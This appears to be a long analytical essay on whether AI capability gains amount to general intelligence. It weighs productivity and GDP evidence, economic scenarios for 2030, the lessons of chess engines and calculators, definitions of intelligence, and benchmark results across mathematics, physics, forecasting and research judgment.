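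Productivity and GDP may also rise for reasons other than workers using AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from relatively low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction. This raises average productivity even if nobody works any faster. Spending on data centres also adds to GDP, whether or not anyone uses AI productively. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board, quoted by Axios, complain that AI investment has no separate line in the national accounts, and much of the equipment is imported, which offsets part of the boost to GDP.

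AI has spread unevenly across industries, so comparing them should help show its effect on productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But a few industries account for most of the national pickup in productivity growth since late 2022, and AI adoption does little to explain which ones. In the charts of their Kansas City Fed (2026) bulletin, differences in adoption account for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, and under 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth has changed since the 2010s. The correlation between adoption and productivity growth would also appear if fast-growing industries were quicker to buy AI.

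Most private-sector economists put the effect of generative AI at 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year, according to the Canadian bank BMO. Anthropic's researchers estimated a potential 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 a few months later. An effect of 0.1 to 0.3 points is very hard to detect because revisions to the official figures can be as large. The official year-over-year growth rate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 2.1% to 2.4% when it was revised weeks after the first estimate.

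### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect assumptions about AI to economic results. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It includes no estimate of how likely each scenario is. All figures in the table are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
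|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of all work done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

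The model's core is Acemoglu's formula in slightly different terms. In the substantial scenario, AI raises total factor productivity by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because automation also makes it worthwhile to build more machines and data centres. This extra capital accounts for most of the other five percentage points.

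All three scenarios start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of tasks and people used it about 10% of the times those tasks came up, or for about 1.4% of all work. The share is this low even though 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, according to The Nightly, because most of them use it for a few tasks and only some of the time. With these estimates and the starting gains that Korinek and colleagues assume, the formula gives a total productivity gain from AI so far of between 0.25% and 0.4%. Spread over the two years or so since their base year, that is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, in line with the mainstream estimates that BMO cites.

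The three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so weak effects today fit both a technology whose impact stays small and the first stage of the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues conclude that the data can't yet rule out any of them.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and most of the automation of AI research, both of which would matter a great deal for superintelligence. AI speeds up research only slightly in the model, because research budgets rise in line with GDP and research still depends on physical work. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, an estimate that Korinek and colleagues say is probably too low. The model's results are therefore not evidence against Patel's forecast, which relies on AI automating AI research.

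### Explosive ability without explosive growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that the explosion in AI capabilities has begun and will continue, but that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would still be a large increase from about 2% today. A country that grows by 4.7% a year is twice as rich after 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6% is ten times as rich.

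They accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion. Labour normally limits growth, because adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. But in their view the explosion requires five conditions to hold together.

1. Automation has to be fast and cover the whole economy. The starting point is the 1.4% of work that Korinek and colleagues estimate.
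2. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. If tax advice becomes ten times cheaper and people buy three times as much of it, they spend only 30% of what they used to. Their money moves to things that AI has not made cheap, such as messy jobs, services that people value for human contact, and scarce physical inputs. Further improvements in tax advice then add less and less to growth.
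3. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. The owners of capital would therefore have to do nearly all the extra buying and investing.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much of the gain. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and fixing them has become the slow part.
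5. AI has to automate research and development, and technology has to grow explosively as a result.

Long lists of requirements can make almost anything look improbable. If each of the five conditions had a 60% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time. But they are clearly related, since an AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate much of research too.

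The fifth condition is also probably not always necessary. Growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario with almost no help from faster research, because the share of work that AI does rises so quickly. In Epoch AI's growth model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, although the result depends on how much the remaining tasks limit output. This is consistent with Amdahl's law. If AI did 30% of the work for free, output would rise by 43%, which is a modest total gain but very fast growth if it happens in two or three years.

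Such a burst would end once AI had taken over the work it could do, so keeping growth above 10% for a decade probably requires something like the fifth condition. Moll and Imas seem more persuasive about long periods of very high growth than about a single exceptional year. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which leaves some room for the burst that their 10% forecast rules out.

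Growth can be low even if AI is highly capable, but low growth does show that AI isn't yet doing most of the economy's work. Bouchard was right that a system widely used in place of people would show up in the statistics, but that depends on use as well as ability. If the AI of the extreme scenario existed today, it could more than double productivity on half of all tasks. But if people used it as rarely as they use current models, the formula of Korinek and colleagues gives a productivity gain of only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 2.4%. Spread over four years, that is 0.6 percentage points a year, less than the unexplained difference between the last two business cycles.

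## What chess engines and calculators show

Step 3 of the inference, that the growing capability is general, faces an old objection: a steep trend past human level in one domain is no evidence of a path to superiority in all of them. Pocket calculators have multiplied faster and more accurately than any person for half a century. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for decades afterwards. A chart of their strength over those years would have shown a steep line crossing human level without slowing down, but it would have been a mistake to expect that progress to lead to a machine that could run a shop. On this view, the charts of LLM progress may show the same kind of trend.

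### Why the skill does not transfer

A calculator follows a fixed procedure that engineers worked out in advance. To add 27 and 15, it does roughly what a child does on paper, adding 7 and 5, keeping the 2 and carrying the 1, except that it usually works with binary digits. It performs the same steps whatever the numbers stand for. It can't tell whether a word problem calls for adding or multiplying, and it still couldn't if it were a million times faster.

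A traditional chess program combines a search through possible sequences of moves with an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives +3 and −2 for the positions after A, and +1 and 0 for those after B, where higher numbers are better for the program. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. The program plays B, even though A could lead to the best single position. This rule, called minimax, also allows a shortcut. Once the program has calculated that B guarantees 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, without examining the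 other reply.

Stockfish, a free program that won the main computer championship in 2016, searched 70 million positions a second in this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish's evaluation function at the time as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Since 2020 Stockfish has also used a small neural network, but it evaluates only chess positions.

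Minimax works for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A chess engine's evaluation function doesn't carry over, because a bonus for a safe king is meaningless in Go or in tax law. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

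DeepMind's AlphaZero got rid of the hand-picked features. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network does alone. The program plays games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

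AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched only 80,000 positions a second. The same algorithm also beat the leading programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each of three games, though people often describe it as one program that mastered all three. The training method was fairly general, but each trained network could play only one game. Plaat notes that people also had to fit the network's inputs and outputs to each game, and that nothing AlphaZero learned in one game carried over to the next.

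### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated *A* who meets a player rated *B* has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If *B* is rated 750 points higher than *A*, the exponent is 1.875, 10 to that power is about 75, and *A*'s expected score is 1/76, or 1.3%. In 100 games, *A* might get two or three draws and lose the rest. By the same formula, AlphaZero's score of 64 out of 100 against Stockfish corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 points.

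The best engines are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists, roughly 750 points above the highest rating any person has held, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, because Elo ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who play one another, and engines now play almost entirely against engines. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any prediction about their games against each other. Engines are clearly far stronger than people, but the expected score of 1.3% for a player rated 750 points lower illustrates the Elo formula and is not a measured result.

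The Elo formula describes the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with an opponent in place of a benchmark, so a chart of rising Elo ratings can look much like a chart of rising ECI scores. But the ECI is better evidence of general ability because it draws on many kinds of test. This advantage disappears if the tests have little in common except that AI companies train for all of them.

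### Three definitions of general intelligence

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but poor evidence of it in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for other things. A program may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet therefore thinks it is a confusion to accuse critics of AI of changing their standard for intelligence whenever a computer meets it.

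Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Skill alone doesn't count because developers can produce it by supplying enough of either. Deep Blue's developers supplied built-in knowledge, while OpenAI trained its Five system on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. Five beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, much weaker players found reliable ways to beat it.

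AlphaZero learned chess in much less time than any person, but it needed far more experience. Its training processed about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 steps of 4,096 each), whereas a person who studied 1,000 positions a day for 50 years would see about 18 million.

The definition also accounts for how much a task differs from the practice for it, which Chollet calls generalisation difficulty. This is the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing once one has the shortest program that performs best in training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down and the training program leaves 100 of them to find, the difficulty is 0.1. If the difficulty is 0, the practice covered everything, and success shows no ability to handle anything new.

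Legg and Hutter define intelligence by performance and make it general by adding up performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, and *V* is the reward the system can expect there, which is at most 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the total. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million. A crude learning program that did slightly better than Deep Blue in one such environment would score higher overall, unless Deep Blue made up the difference in other environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's intelligence is very low.

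No one can calculate this score exactly, because no procedure can find *K* for every environment. The weights also favour simple environments that nobody may care about, so a system with a high score wouldn't necessarily be useful. But the formula shows why improving at one complicated task adds almost nothing to general intelligence defined in this way.

The third definition is easier to apply. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. Its examples date from September 2023.

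| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | people doing small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none yet |
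| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero | none yet |

"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. It places Deep Blue three performance levels above ChatGPT, but it classes Deep Blue as narrow and ChatGPT as general. Stockfish is already at the highest level for narrow systems, and getting better at chess can't make it general.

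But two columns are too few to show a system gradually becoming more general, which is what matters for step 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which sets out both scales, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for this and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system can do and how varied they are. The choice of definition matters too. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that his benchmark measures only aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Deep Blue and calculators fail all three definitions. LLMs are harder to classify because they can look general under a performance definition and much less so under Chollet's.

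### Where the analogy holds and where it may fail

Chess engines show that a machine can be superhuman at a task people find hard without being generally intelligent. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what chess involves in people, including planning, complex perception and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue needed almost none of these abilities, though researchers had assumed that a chess program would. People with broad abilities can learn chess, but in Chollet's words "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". Similarly, the fact that people need broad abilities to prove famous theorems doesn't show that a machine does.

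However, the analogy can't show that LLMs are narrow, because it assumes that they are. Chess engines improved for decades, but each remained confined to its game. One LLM can switch between very different kinds of work without anyone rebuilding it, which AlphaZero could not do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a clear trend since Deep Blue from specialised systems towards general-purpose ones.

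A sceptic can reply that one network with many skills may be little more than many narrow systems in one package. Chollet's point about buying skill applies to each practice environment that AI companies buy for their models. Only evidence about LLMs can settle this, by showing whether training on some tasks improves performance on others.

Work on game-playing machines has brought general intelligence somewhat nearer. Plaat describes a slow movement towards more general methods, though developers partly undid it by tuning programs for particular games. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples possible continuations and doesn't need a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero learned by self-play, without records of human games, and its successor MuZero learned the rules as well. In 2019, Chollet knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games, but DeepMind has since adapted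 its method to matrix multiplication and theorem proving. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trained AlphaZero, to train LLMs. The objection is therefore right about calculators and Deep Blue but too strong for AlphaZero.

Chess and Go, both games with a clear winner, give some support to step 5, the claim that continued growth passes human level by a wide margin. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs kept improving steadily for two decades after Deep Blue's victory.

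### Does a borrowed chess engine count?

LLMs can also use narrow systems. General-purpose LLMs have usually played chess far worse than Stockfish, but an LLM with access to a computer can download Stockfish and copy its moves. Some would call this cheating. Secretly consulting an engine during a tournament doesn't make a person a better player, so it seems odd to credit an LLM with Stockfish's skill.

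In most other settings, though, people are free to use tools, and others judge them by the results. Clients don't expect an accountant to do long division by hand. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because testing the model alone would be less informative about how the system performs in use. They concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, since a history quiz with internet access tests searching instead of memory. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI.

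Morris and colleagues left open whether people should be allowed tools when AI is compared with them, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, it might be reasonable to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

Giving a person and an LLM the same tools largely resolves the chess case. If both copy Stockfish's moves, they play equally well, so their results no longer distinguish them. They can still differ in how well they recognise that a problem calls for an engine, find or write one, and interpret its output. An LLM, unlike a calculator, can do some of this, and the ability is fairly general because it applies wherever a suitable tool exists or the LLM can write one. It helps less with work such as calming an angry client, for which nobody has a reliable program. An estimate of what an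 AI could do in the world should therefore include the engine, but an assessment of how general its intelligence is should give it credit only for choosing, building and using the engine.

Letting people use the same tools as the AI creates a further problem for definitions of superintelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, observe that people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard keeps rising. People could even match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this, they require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They also consider defining a system as superintelligent if it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. They don't adopt this definition, but chess players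 have in effect been testing their engines against it since the 1990s.

### When engines stopped needing help

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer during games. It ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess shortly before, so the computers seem to have removed much of his advantage, although two short matches are weak evidence.

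In 2005 an online chess tournament let any combination of people and computers enter. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, did badly by itself. The best engines were already at least as strong as the best human players, but a person who used them well could still improve on their play.

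That advantage shrank over roughly the next decade. People disagree about when it ended, but strong players now generally accept that overruling a top engine in an ordinary game does more harm than good. If people can still contribute, it is probably in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main federation allows engines. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, but this doesn't prove that people add nothing, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw.

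Human players stopped improving on chess engines' decisions while they were still sometimes right when they disagreed with the engine. Suppose a player and an engine disagree about ten equally important moves, and the player is right about three. Overruling the engine every time would do more harm than good. The player can help only by knowing which three moves to insist on, and that becomes harder as the engine's mistakes become rarer and subtler.

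Chess engines spent perhaps 10 to 20 years as useful tools that still benefited from expert help. This is a problem for the better-tool reading if it assumes that experts will always add something to the machines that help them. Calculators have needed no help with arithmetic for decades, yet an accountant with a calculator still does far better than a calculator alone, because arithmetic is only a small part of accounting. Choosing moves, by contrast, is all a chess player does in a game. Whether LLMs turn out more like chess engines or calculators depends on how much of a job they become able to do.

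"Tool" can also mean something that serves people's purposes, whether or not it needs their help. In this sense Stockfish is still a tool, since players use it to train and to analyse their games. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that even if people could add nothing to a superintelligence's thinking, they would still have to use it to get results they find worthwhile.

The history of chess engines gives no way to estimate how long human help will remain valuable in other work. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a program can easily practise against itself millions of times. A company can't replay a merger to learn which advice was best, and its managers may still disagree about that years later. People may remain useful in such work for much longer than they did in chess.

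## How general the gains of current models are

Step 3 of the inference requires that training an LLM on some tasks also improves its performance on others, including tasks nobody thought to train it on. Otherwise its gains in translation, programming and mathematics might be three separate advances.

### What the two views predict

Training may give an LLM a single ability that it applies to any task, or a large collection of narrow skills that share a network. Both views predict rising scores on everything companies train for, but they lead to different predictions about other tasks.

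| Case | One general ability | Many separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of task with no practice | Performance close to that on familiar tasks | Poor performance until companies build practice for it |
| Heavy practice in mathematics alone | Other subjects improve too | Other subjects stay where they were |
| Two models of the same date and cost | The one that is better at one thing is better at most things | Each is better at what its developer chose to train |

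Few people fully hold either view, since a skill can carry over to similar tasks but not to distant ones. Pretraining covers so much text that a model has read something about almost every job, so an "untrained" task here means one for which no company supplied scored practice.

### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one kind of test therefore predicts its rank on a different kind nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a similar test.

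Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. If *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share that this sum accounts for is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the differences between 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88 between each pair of benchmarks. The lowest possible share for five benchmarks is 20%, which would mean they were unrelated. The comparable share in human intelligence tests is usually 40% to 60%. With a related method, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted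 for 75% of the differences between 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Other analyses find less evidence of a single general ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although every benchmark contributes to it positively. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two older studies. One, from 2023, found three factors in 29 models (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning). The other found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the population of models and to sets of benchmarks that are too small and too alike. The choice of benchmarks can matter. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only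 0.04 between a test of short programming problems and a test of hard general knowledge, though that figure may come from as few as five models.

Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that models have a general ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Similarly, newer models have had more computing power, data and practice of every kind. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of the developer's overall effort and a separate skill that has no effect on any other benchmark. If the variance of effort across models is three times that of each separate skill, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.75. With ten benchmarks, one component then accounts for 78% of the differences between models, even though no skill carries over to any other. The study of 156 models found about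 the same share.

Comparing children of the same age avoids this problem. For models, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It also says that current models differ on some of the benchmarks that look highly correlated. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the two leading models of autumn 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind in software.

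Model size is another shared cause. In the 2023 study with three factors, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's parameter count. The subtitle of the other older study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), raises the question of whether the common factor indicates intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned. Size explained only about a quarter of the variation in that factor, so something else must also have raised the scores together.

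Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability* that the models partly shape the benchmarks. A test on which every model scores zero is of little use, so the tests in circulation tend to be ones on which models are already improving. The correlations rule out the possibility that each skill improves independently, but they are weak evidence for step 3 because both views predict them.

### How broad the best results are

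Language models now produce results at or beyond expert level in several very different fields. In mathematics, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. The next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with Claude in November.

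In theoretical computer science, models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, a cleverer method could reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of *n*, but no further. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also found a refutation, and a computer checked its proof in Lean. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which means people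 came to understand the result as well as accept it.

These results are better evidence of how far models can go in one kind of work than of how many kinds they can do. All of them are proofs, though on subjects as different as waves, prime numbers and logic puzzles.

Theoretical physics is a step further away. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in areas from fluid flow to black holes. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. The experts' main contribution was to choose the questions, often by changing the assumptions of a calculation in one of their recent papers, and to solve them in advance. The agents then had to find the relevant literature, adapt the equations, write programs to solve them and report an answer, all without hints.

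The grading was automatic. Since two correct formulas can look very different, the organisers gave each problem specific numerical inputs so that the answer would be a number nobody could guess. For example, one problem asks for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light inside a solid, at two particular axion masses. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of $2.33. The 49 include several answers that at first seemed wrong. In each case, the experts found an error in their own solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

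Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Both models also solved 46 without web access, although many of the problems require formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This partly supports the many-skills view, since some of what looks like general ability is a very large stock of knowledge. But memory alone can't supply an unpublished answer. Agents built on weaker models used a published formula for five dimensions on a problem set in four, a mistake one would expect from memory without understanding, while Astra adapted the formula correctly.

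A model can get the right answer without giving a complete argument. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the parts of each physics solution against a marking scheme. Five models fully solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that asked for a known result, and between 19% and 74% of those that changed the theory's assumptions. Tools helped most of the models with the changed problems, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. The problems differ from those in TheoPhysEval, so the lower scores don't contradict Astra's.

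OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models designing proteins that attach to chosen targets, a task usually done with specialised software. The models worked out designs by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Such designs need physical testing, and about 11% of the proteins attached to their targets in the laboratory, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A random protein would almost never attach to a given target, so this is a real ability, although the specialised models contributed to the result.

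Of the fields on this list, forecasting most resembles everyday judgment, because forecasters have to weigh vague and conflicting evidence about politics, business and many other subjects. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

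This breadth is hard to explain as the result of a few narrow skills. But in every case, someone had first turned the problem into a precise question, and a proof checker, a laboratory test or later events would eventually show whether the answer was right.

### Puzzles that nobody practised

The first row of the table is hard to test because companies can train their models for any public benchmark. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, is designed to avoid this by using puzzles unlike anything in the training data. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal, so it must work out the rules by trial and error.

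Models' scores rose from near zero to 100% within months. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and its successor Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). On the 25 public games, it used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline.

Sceptics can no longer cite failure at new puzzles as evidence that models only recombine what they have seen, but it is less clear whether the result shows general intelligence. Chollet's definition counts all the experience a system has had, and a model that had practised on thousands of other invented games would have had plenty. Games also have a clear win condition, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. The many-skills view predicts a jump like the one from 1.5% to 100% once companies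 build practice for a test. However, the test's organisers attributed Opus 5's rise to better logical reasoning, which would help with other tasks too.

Despite its perfect score, GPT-6.2 Astra isn't good at everything. The same 凤凰网 article reports that one early tester called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, but also praised its code reviews and its skill at operating a computer. Another tester found it basically unusable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

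### Judgment

Compared with experts, models are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. In a June 2026 evaluation by METR (2026), Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models design new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers score the designs. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. The two assessments could both be true if a design can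 be acceptable without being worth using. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On evaluation design, at least, models have improved in a year, from a low starting point.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers strongly preferred one over the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with their choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

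With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's result could therefore just about be luck, especially since it was the best of several models. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and one scored below it. These results show no progress on TASTE, even though models proved famous conjectures during the same months. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, and experts can share mistaken preferences.

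Results in political science are more encouraging. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Graders who didn't know the source of each proposal compared it with a summary of a well-known paper by the political economist Jim Snyder. They judged separately which study would answer its question more convincingly and which question was more worth answering. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Designs from almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's, but these models' questions still mostly lost to his.

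The bar for designs was lower than it sounds, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old, methods have improved since, and the models had seen summaries of 22 of his papers as examples. The result on questions is weak because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a good question in their field partly because a person came up with it, in which case a model could not win however intelligent it was.

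Physicists report a similar division. Chandra and colleagues observe that current agents, when asked for new problems, concentrate on details that a person might find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. These impressions, which they say they can't quantify, fit the fact that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite near-perfect scores on its calculations.

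### Is it because some answers are easy to check?

The usual explanation for this pattern is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but someone who chooses a research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good one.

The timing of recent progress partly supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results up to six months ahead. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models arrived in 2024, when companies were also starting to use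 much more reinforcement learning.

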